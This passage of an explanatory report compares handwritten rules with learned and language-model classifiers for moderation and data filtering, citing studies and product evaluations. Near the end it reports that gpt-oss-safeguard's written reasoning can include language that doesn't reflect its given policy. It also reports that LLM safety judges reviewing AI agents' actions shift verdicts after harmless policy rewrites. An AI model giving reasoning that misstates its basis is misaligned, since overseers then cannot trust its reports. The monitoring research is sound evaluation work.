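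In June 2014 the team added to the list about 100,000 rules that a program had extracted from labelled products. Chimera then declined to classify 18% fewer products, and its precision stayed at 92% or above. At ten seconds per rule, an analyst would need about seven working weeks to read the new rules. The analysts reviewed the doubtful ones "whenever they have time".

### Reddit's AutoModerator and YouTube's word filters

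Walmart paid people to maintain its rules, whereas Reddit relies on volunteers. The moderators of each Reddit community can write rules for AutoModerator, a program that searches posts for words and patterns and removes matching posts or holds them for review. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) studied AutoModerator in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* by working as moderators for over a year and interviewing 16 others.

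MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reports that AutoModerator reliably catches the words on its list, which spares moderators some tedious and upsetting reading. AutoModerator also removes posts that quote an offensive remark to discuss it, and the writers then ask a moderator to restore them. Robert Peck, who moderated two large picture communities, said he would be "lost without it", although it can't analyse images and relies on their titles.

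Moderators usually revise a rule after it has made a mistake, according to *ModSandbox* (2022), which introduces a tool for testing rules on existing posts before using them. The list therefore becomes a record of past problems, and the people who remember those problems may leave. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, notes that the author of a community's rules may have "vanished" years ago. A new moderator who doesn't know why a rule exists has good reason to leave it alone, so old rules tend to accumulate.

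People who publish videos have the same difficulty with worse tools. ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, reports on interviews with 19 of them in 2020 and 2021. Most large platforms gave them little more than a text box for unwanted phrases. One person's list had over 100 phrases, including alternative spellings. Shagun Jhaver, one of the researchers, says in Rutgers' *FilterBuddy tool is designed to protect minority content creators from online hate* that users on many platforms couldn't search their own list.

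Twelve of the 19 wanted to see how many comments each phrase had caught and read those comments. Fifteen wanted to arrange their phrases in groups. Three avoided word filters altogether because they feared losing harmless comments. One YouTuber with more than 100,000 followers knew that the filter was holding back friendly comments but had no energy left to go through them. False alarms can therefore continue for months after someone notices them.

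Jhaver, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a tool, FilterBuddy, to meet these needs and present it in *Designing Word Filter Tools for Creator-led Comment Moderation*. When a user types a new phrase, FilterBuddy shows the past comments it would have caught. It groups spelling variants, plots each group's matches over time, and lets users share lists. One participant was about to add a swear word, saw that it would remove a friend's jokes, and changed her mind. Eight video makers gave favourable feedback, but that doesn't show whether their filters would stay more accurate over several years.

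### Publishing the list

A published list lets outsiders find faults that its owner has missed or ignored. Dodge and colleagues could measure what the C4 blocklist removed because anyone could download the list. By contrast, only a lawsuit revealed the keywords in the case of the cancelled humanities grants.

Publishing the list also helps people evade it, since they can see which spellings it doesn't cover. This matters more when the writers are spammers or harassers, who have a strong reason to look. Customers with a faulty charger want the company to notice their complaint. If the company answers flagged messages first, though, customers who know the list may add "terrible" to ordinary questions to get a faster reply.

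Secrecy gives limited protection, because a determined writer can post several versions of a comment and see which ones stay up. It probably slows evasion more than it prevents it, though none of these studies measured the delay.

For some rules, the owner wants writers to adapt. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) describe Post Guidance, a Reddit feature that checks a post against the moderators' rules while someone is writing it. In one example, the pattern `\?$` checks whether the title ends in a question mark. If it doesn't, the writer sees a message that the community accepts only questions. Adding the question mark usually gives the moderators what they wanted, unlike respelling an insult to avoid a match. Publishing a rule is therefore safest when it describes the required behaviour itself, and riskiest when it matches words that merely tend to accompany bad behaviour.

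An owner who can't publish every entry can still publish the category definition and the measured error rates, and let a few trusted outsiders inspect the unpublished entries. The people ADL interviewed similarly hoped to share lists with others who faced the same abuse, but they trusted only lists from people who understood their community.

### Retraining and entanglement

Unlike editing a list, retraining can pick up "won't connect" without anyone having to think of it, if the new labelled texts contain the phrase often enough. But retraining can also change the model's other weights.

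In a 2015 paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley and colleagues at Google called this entanglement and summed it up as "changing anything changes everything". The cause can lie outside the classifier. Suppose the company retrains a linear model after adding a menu to its contact form, and customers who choose "Fault" have that word inserted at the top of their message. "Fault" predicts complaints so well that the program gives it a weight of +2.5 and lowers "terrible" from +3 to +1 and "broken" from +2 to +0.5. With a threshold of 3, the scores for one message would be:

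| Message: "The charger arrived broken and the box looked terrible" | Learned model | Handwritten list with "Fault" added at +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the menu | 5, flagged | 5, flagged |
| With "Fault" inserted | 4, flagged | 8, flagged |
| After the web team removes the menu | 1.5, missed | 5, flagged |

The web team had no reason to expect removing a menu to affect the classifier. The handwritten list is safer because adding "Fault" didn't change its other weights. The same problem can occur in a neural network, without a table of weights to show it.

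Finding the cause of a learned classifier's mistake takes a specialist. In Chimera, it was often unclear whether to correct the training data, add more, choose different features or adjust the settings, and even the developers sometimes needed several attempts.

A model that nobody retrains avoids this problem, but it doesn't reflect changes in the language after the date of its training data. Its owner therefore regularly needs fresh labels to measure and correct the resulting decline in performance. A word list also needs fresh labels for measurement, so it reduces the need for labels mainly in correction.

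### The closure of Perspective

A hosted model spares its users most of this work but leaves them dependent on the supplier. A current example is Perspective, a service that rates how toxic a comment is. Jigsaw, a part of Google, has offered it free since 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will run until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw won't help users directly with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

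Users had already lost some control before the announcement. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers came to depend on a tool that they didn't control and that nobody had properly validated. Among other problems, they describe how Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions or publishing a full record of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of text snippets with a later version, about 10,000 snippets went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A website that removed comments above a fixed score could have seen a similar drop in removals and mistaken it for a change in its users' behaviour.

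Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to update the model, since insults and coded language change. By updating it, Jigsaw did maintenance that users would otherwise have had to do themselves. But without version numbers, nobody could tell whether scores had changed because the comments were different or because the classifier was. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun the old measurements. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and they have published its scores for 5.9 million snippets so that later researchers have a basis for comparison.

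Moving to another hosted model brings the same risk. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, is also free, and the model name its users call always refers to the latest version. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes discussion software, people who relied on Perspective were advised to use a general language model instead. One of them had found Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate, and learned that it was already several versions out of date.

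Hartmann and colleagues recommend models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. A company that keeps its own copy of the model, the software and any prompt can get the same scores in ten years. But it has to notice for itself when the model becomes less accurate on what its customers write. A company can keep and rerun a word list in the same way, with much less to store.

### Whether rules still cost too much

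In 2013, Chiticariu, Li and Reiss surveyed 41 commercial systems for information extraction, the task of pulling facts such as names and prices out of text. Suganthan G.C. and colleagues report that 27 of the 41 used only rules, while academic researchers regarded rules as a dead end. Companies valued rules because they could trace an error, correct it and add what they knew about the subject. The survey didn't cover classification, but Chimera's team gave much the same reasons.

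There seems to be no equally broad survey for 2025 or 2026, but handwritten rules are still heavily used in some places. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes AutoModerator as one of the two main ways posts come to Reddit moderators' attention, alongside user reports. Reddit is now building an alternative, Rules Hub, in which a language model judges whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule. Moderators choose whether the tool warns them about such posts or removes them automatically. Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities. In August 2026 it opened the tool to all newly created communities (Loupia, *Reddit lance un hub IA pour aider les modérateurs*, 2026). The design company ZURB reports that a Reddit vice-president called the tool "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, although that remains the aim.

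The old objection to rules was that they took too much labour. CONSTRUE's pilot needed six person-months for six topics. Language models have largely removed this labour. mySociety found that they "massively reduced the labour time" of writing its 1,500 patterns. The finished rules can also run quickly, and RuleChef's label a text in a fraction of a millisecond. An AI agent could do much of the routine upkeep that Walmart's analysts never had time for, such as finding redundant entries, counting each entry's matches every night and drafting a replacement when one goes wrong.

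Language models can also label training data cheaply for learned models. At the language-model prices listed in Jevals, a million labels would cost between $23 and $1,500, compared with the $770,000 that Walmart faced, though choosing among 5,000 types would require longer, more expensive requests. Those labels might also be poor; Jev, for example, fell short of the published methods on every task with more than 300 labels. For a simple choice, such as whether a text is a complaint, cheap labels remove much of the cost advantage that rules had over retraining.

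People still have to do some of the work, however cheap labour becomes. When Walmart splits "pants" into two types, or the company decides that a polite refund request now counts as a complaint, a person has to make that decision and label some examples that reflect it. People also have to check some of the labels a language model supplies. Lower writing costs make long lists more likely, and these take a person longer to read. mySociety expects to miss some motions however many patterns it adds. It thinks such rules may be a good stopgap for a few years, until open models become cheap enough for a small charity to run.

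## Combining readable rules with learned models

A company that doesn't want to run a language model on every message can still use one for some of them. It can also use rules to train a model, or split a decision into questions and have a model answer each one. These arrangements differ in how much of a decision a person can read:

| Arrangement | What a person can read | What stays opaque | What an edit does |
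|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, then a model | Why a text did or didn't go to the model | The model's verdict | Changes which texts the model sees |
| Rules that label training texts | Why each training text got its label | The trained model | Nothing until someone retrains the model |
| Fixed questions that a model answers | The questions, the answers and how they combine | Why the model gave each answer | Affects only texts that reach the edited question |
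| Written policy that a model applies | The policy | How the model applies it | May change any label |

### A word list in front of a model

Rules can settle the clear cases and leave the rest to a model, as RuleChef can do with texts that none of its rules match. If the rules decide a share *c* of the texts with accuracy *aᵣ*, and the model decides the rest with accuracy *aₘ*, the overall accuracy is

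*c · aᵣ + (1 − c) · aₘ*

Suppose a company uses rules to decide 60% of its messages and sends the harder 40% to a learned model. If the rules get 97% of their messages right and the model gets 90% right, overall accuracy is 94.2%. If the model would have got 98% of the easy messages right, using it for everything would give 94.8%. The company loses 0.6 points of accuracy by using the rules, but it can explain 60% of its decisions and pays for 60% fewer calls to the model.

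Rules can also pick out candidates for a model to check. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this to keep information relevant to biological weapons out of a language model's training data. They had another language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers, and kept 6,178 of the terms. Documents containing at least two of these terms went to a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a fairly small neural network, which decided whether to remove them. All other documents stayed in the training data.

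The list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main collection for the next stage, and 9.36% of those in a smaller collection used at the end of training. In the smaller collection, the network then removed 4.96% of all documents and kept almost half of those the list had flagged.

On test documents, the list had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% on a set built from scientific papers and 44% when the set also included ordinary web pages. The true recall is probably lower, because the blocklist had already selected the web pages in the test, so any relevant pages with fewer than two of the terms were left out.

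Such misses matter because the network never receives a document that the list fails to flag. The system's recall is the list's recall multiplied by the model's recall on the documents it receives. The complaint list would be a poor first stage because its estimated recall is 0.70, so the system would miss about 30% of complaints even with a perfect model. A first-stage list should have more entries and a lower threshold. Its precision matters less because the model can remove false alarms.

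O'Brien and colleagues also trained language models on the filtered data. Without filtering, average accuracy was 39.7% on tests of the unwanted knowledge, and the average score on general tests was 56.1%. When they removed everything the list picked out, these averages fell to 29.9% and 55.5%. When the network reviewed the documents used at the end of training, they were 30.4% and 57.9%. The network therefore seems to have saved useful documents without restoring much of the unwanted knowledge.

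Anyone can check why a document stayed if it contains none of the listed terms. For a removed document, a reader can see which terms sent it to the network, but not why the network rejected it. The share of documents removed also depends heavily on the network's threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set it at 0.0105, and raising it to 0.5 in both collections cut the share removed from the smaller collection to 2.02%.

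### Rules that label the training data

CheXbert, the radiology model described earlier, was trained mostly on labels from a rule program. Snorkel, which Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2017, turned this approach into a general method. People write short rules, each of which assigns a label to a text or abstains. Snorkel uses how often the rules agree to estimate how reliable each one is, without hand-labelled texts. It then combines the rules' outputs into a probability for each text and trains a model on those probabilities.

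A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three rules vote on every message and their mistakes are unrelated. If rules *i* and *j* are right with probabilities *aᵢ* and *aⱼ*, the share of messages on which they agree, *Aᵢⱼ*, satisfies

*2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)*

With three rules, the agreement rates between pairs are enough to work out each rule's accuracy, if every rule does better than chance. If rule 1 agrees with each of the others on 66% of messages, and rules 2 and 3 agree on 58%, then rule 1 is right 90% of the time and the others 70%. If complaints make up half of all messages, and rule 1 labels a message a complaint but the other two disagree, the odds that it is a complaint are (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7)², or about 1.65 to 1. The message goes into the training data as 62% likely to be a complaint.

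The simple version of this calculation would overrate rules that share words, such as those for "broken" and "arrived broken", because they will often agree whether or not they are right.

A model trained this way can learn words that no rule contains. If customers who write "broken" often add "won't charge", the model may learn to associate "won't charge" with complaints too. However, editing a rule no longer corrects the classifier directly. Someone who removes "critical" from a rule can list every training text whose label changes, but the model in use stays the same until someone retrains it. Even then, the model may still flag the server alerts if too few training labels changed.

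### SemTree: fixed questions, with answers from a model

Single words can't separate "The charger was fine but the box was broken" from "The box was fine but the charger was broken". Asking "Does the message report damage?" and then "Is the product itself damaged?" can separate them. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) builds classifiers from questions like these, each with written criteria for answering yes, no or unknown. A model called the judge answers the first question, the answer determines which question comes next, and the last answer leads to a label.

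A program chooses the order of the questions from the judge's own answers:

1. The judge answers every question in a pool for a set of labelled texts.
2. The program finds the question whose answers best separate the labels and puts it at the top of the tree.
3. It repeats this within each group of texts that received the same answer, until it reaches a limit on depth or group size.
4. Each final group gets the label that is most common among its texts.

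The measure in step 2 is information gain, which is the entropy of the labels before the split minus the average entropy of the groups after it, weighted by group size. Entropy is *H = −Σ p log₂ p*, where *p* is the share of texts with each label. Suppose 50 of 100 messages are complaints, so *H* is 1 before the split. The judge answers "yes" for 50 messages (40 complaints), "no" for 40 (4 complaints) and "unknown" for 10 (6 complaints). The entropies of these groups are 0.72, 0.47 and 0.97, and their weighted average is 0.65, so the information gain is about 0.35.

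The main test used ShARC, a collection of questions about whether a written rule applies to someone. The possible labels are yes, no, irrelevant and "more information needed". With Jev as the judge, the tree was right on 67.70% of 8,276 test cases and used roughly three questions per case. Asking Jev for the final label directly gave 68.23%, so splitting the decision into steps lowered accuracy by only 0.53 percentage points.

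A tree built for a different judge scored 47.87% when Jev answered its questions, because the two models answered the same questions very differently. On one question, the other judge answered "yes" for 199 of 5,243 cases and never answered "unknown", while Jev answered "yes" 2,156 times and "unknown" 1,244 times. A new tree fitted to Jev's answers, using a pool of 12 questions, scored 64.39%. An update to Jev could also change its answers and lower the tree's score, though by less.

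The tree reached 67.70% after a language model read some of its mistakes and proposed eight more questions. Refitting it with the larger set of questions corrected 975 test cases but misclassified 701 that had been right. A change to the whole tree can therefore be as disruptive as retraining a neural network. Correcting one question without refitting is much safer, because it can't affect texts that never reach that question.

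#### Repairs to single questions

On Banking77, the collection of bank customers' questions, Gao, Ding and Sun used a judge trained on 6,001 labelled texts and improved the tree in two steps:

| Version | Accuracy | Points in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 82.04% | 309 |
| After choosing better answer thresholds | 84.83% | 253 |
| After rewording 14 questions and retraining the judge on 83 corrected answers | 86.16% | 223 |

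About two thirds of the improvement came from the thresholds, which set how high the judge's score must be to count as a particular answer. The remaining third required people to review 122 doubtful answers. The reviewers could find errors unusually easily because the correct category of a bank question determines the right answer at every step. In 542 of the original tree's 553 mistakes, at least one answer along the way was wrong. On a harder task, reviewers might disagree about which answer caused a mistake.

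Splitting a rule into separate questions can also help. One rule for Chinese online shops forbids claims that a product makes people taller, except when the claim concerns children's development. When Gao, Ding and Sun asked Jev about the whole rule in one question, it flagged 42 of 65 listings, 24 of them wrongly. When they asked about the claim and the exemption separately, false alarms fell to 5 but misses rose from 0 to 3, so precision rose from 0.43 to 0.75 and recall fell from 1.00 to 0.83. With so few listings, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

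One of the three misses was an advertisement for a seaweed calcium supplement. Jev recognised the claim about height but gave a probability of 0.51 that the claim concerned children, although the advertisement mentioned none. A reviewer can see which answer was wrong, change it to "no", and rerun the tree to get the right label. If the company can train the judge, the reviewer can also save the correction as training data. But the tree doesn't show why Jev gave 0.51. That one narrow question is easier to test than the whole decision would be, but the model's reasons for its answer are still hidden.

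Longer paths bring more chances for error. If each answer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all the answers on a three-question path will be right only 73% of the time. But some wrong answers don't affect the label. In the ShARC tree, two questions each led to the same label whatever the answer, and Jev answered one or the other in 1,786 test cases. Someone reading the tree could delete both questions without changing any labels.

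### A model's verdict as one entry among others

Language models often return a bare label, with no reliable indication of how likely it is to be right. Pospisil (2026), in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering*, suggests treating the label as one input to a logistic regression:

*p = σ(α + β · v)*

Here *v* is 1 if the language model outputs yes and 0 if it outputs no, *α* and *β* are numbers fitted to labelled texts, and *σ* turns the total into a probability. The formula is a weighted list whose only entry is the model's output.

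Pospisil tried it on tweets that experts had labelled as ironic or not. A small Gemini model found 96.5% of the ironic tweets, but its F1 was only 0.747 because it also classified many sincere tweets as ironic. The fitted regression gave a tweet a 0.687 probability of being ironic if the model classified it as ironic and 0.188 if it didn't, which corresponds to an *α* of about −1.46 and a *β* of about 2.25. The test results imply that only about 61% of the tweets the model classified as ironic really were, so 0.687 was somewhat too high, probably because irony was rarer in the test tweets than in the training tweets.

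With one input, the regression can't change which tweets rank highest, but it becomes more useful with several. The company could combine a model's prediction of whether a message is a complaint with whether the message contains certain words, the customer's number of recent orders, and a second prediction of whether a person wrote the message. A table would show how much each input contributed to the score. An editor could reduce the weight of an unreliable prediction but couldn't see what had caused it. Pospisil notes that the regression needs training data, which gives up one attraction of using a language model.

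### Written policies and prompts

The easiest combination to edit is a policy in plain English that a language model reads each time it classifies a text. Baker (2025), in *It's 2025*, had language models write the policy as well, a method he calls Narrative Learning. One model rewrites the policy based on some right and wrong classifications, and a cheaper model applies it. This repeats until the results on a validation set stop improving. The final classifier takes a majority vote among three policies.

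Baker tested the method on tabular data rather than text. One set of instructions for predicting who survived the *Titanic* had four steps, including a rule that predicted death for anyone travelling with four or more siblings or spouses. Baker described the passengers as medical patients so that the models couldn't rely on facts about the ship learned in training.

Narrative Learning was more accurate than all seven simpler methods Baker tried on five of six datasets. On the *Titanic* data, it scored 78.4%, against 76.5% for the best of the seven. These comparisons are hard to trust because one of the seven, which always guesses the most common label, scored below 50% on five datasets that each have only two labels. Always guessing the other label would have done better, which suggests that the test sets were small or unlike the training data. On the sixth dataset, about credit, Narrative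 Learning was slightly less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

Baker argues that the text a person reads is then the classifier itself, not an approximate explanation of it. That is only partly true, because the result also depends on the model that applies the text. Baker had to abandon one small model, phi-4, because it couldn't follow the instructions. Ordinary code can run rules as exact as those for the *Titanic* without misreading them, so they don't need a language model.

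A model is more useful when a policy requires judgement, and OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for such policies. It writes out its reasoning before giving a label. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), when given several policies at once, the larger version labelled 46.3% of texts correctly for every policy, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with thinking. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 92.6% accuracy on each. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, the larger version's F1 was 0.793, slightly below GPT-5's 0.810.

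The written reasoning makes the model look more readable than it is. OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform the model. Because the model is slow, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first in some areas, and its internal version of the model reviews only what they flag. These classifiers serve much the same purpose as the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*.

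OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced ready-made gpt-oss-safeguard policies that developers can adapt instead of writing their own from scratch.

### How much the wording matters

Someone who edits a policy wants changes in meaning to affect the labels and changes in style to have no effect. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both. They gave five language models records of what AI agents had done, along with a safety policy, and asked whether each agent had acted safely. They then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, which three people confirmed for each rewrite. Because a model can change its answer even when nothing else has changed, they also repeated identical requests and subtracted that rate of disagreement:

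| Model | Identical requests: verdicts that differed | Same-meaning rewrites: extra changes | Exceptions moved to the front: extra changes | Strict policy made lenient: verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
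| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Three of the four small models changed more verdicts after harmless rewrites of the policy than would be expected by chance. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front had an especially large effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. GPT-5.6-sol, the one large model, changed no more verdicts than would be expected by chance, though it fairly often gave different answers to identical requests.

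The models Weng and colleagues tested clearly responded to the policy's meaning. Making the policy more lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, while harmless rewrites changed at most about 10% more than chance. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the models respond to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". Still, a company would want to know if reorganising its complaint policy changed 6% of its labels. Reordering a word list changes no labels as long as the scores are simply added up.

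Other tests found larger effects. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of a prompt shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings, while replacing words with synonyms made no clear difference. Some of the sensitivity comes from leaving out instructions, and Pecher and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt removed most of that part. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that rewording the text under review can also change the label it gets from six models that screen for unsafe content.

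Deliberate edits can have side effects too. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, repaired the written instructions for sorting news reports about political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. The instructions allowed a body with bullet wounds to count as an assassination, even if the report gave no sign that anyone had targeted the victim. Tai and Li required such a sign and clarified when to use the category "other". On held-out reports, F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. F1 for riots also rose, from 0.725 to 0.771, although they hadn't edited that entry and could only find this side effect by testing.

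An edit that helps one model may not help another. In a second set of instructions, about how politicians claim credit, Tai and Li revised one category to correct mistakes by Google's Gemma. Gemma's F1 for that category rose by 0.044, but Meta's Llama's F1 fell by 0.029 for the same category and by 0.054 for a neighbouring one. A company that changes its language model should therefore retest its policy, even if the policy's wording stays the same.

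Tai and Li also give a test for deciding whether to edit the written instructions. They read five to ten mistakes of each kind and asked whether the instructions clearly supported the correct label. If so, they blamed the model; if people had given similar texts different labels, they blamed the labels. They revised the instructions only when the same unclear passage explained most of the mistakes. They left the instructions for government attacks on civilians unchanged, despite a recall of only 0.46, because people had labelled nearly identical reports differently.
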